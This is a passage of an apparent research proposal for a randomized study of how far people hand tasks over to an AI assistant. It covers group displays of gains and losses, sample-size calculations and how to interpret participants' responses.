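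Everyone would take the same short tests without AI, because a test might itself remind people of what they are losing. The researchers could measure the time saved, rather than rely on guesses, by making the assistant unavailable for a few randomly chosen small tasks. METR's experience suggests that the heaviest users will leave if there are too many of these tasks. The display should cover gains and losses over the same period and give no advice, because a display that looks like a warning would push people to cut down on AI use.

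All three groups would have the same simple controls for letting AI do more or less. The displays would stop after six months, and the researchers would follow everyone for three more months to see whether any change lasted. The other two groups would see their combined consequences only after that, so that every participant could say whether she accepted her total.

The main measure would be how far each person had moved from her own target. Suppose half of the people with the usual chat window hand over more than they had meant to. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in another group, the researchers would need about 385 people in each of the three groups, or 1,155 in all. They should probably recruit at least 1,500, because some will drop out.

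People would be rejecting the results of their handovers if, after seeing the combined consequences, they called their total too large and moved back towards their targets, while people who saw only a count did not. If both groups cut their handovers equally, the number alone might have startled them, or they might have disliked feeling that someone was counting. People would be endorsing their totals if they could describe their losses accurately, left the controls unchanged and said they accepted the totals. Some might find that they had met every target with room to spare, and hand over more.

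The researchers would have to report these responses person by person as well as on average. If half the participants cut their handovers by a fifth and the other half, starting from the same level, increased theirs by a fifth, the average wouldn't change, and the display would seem to have had no effect even though it had changed what everyone did.
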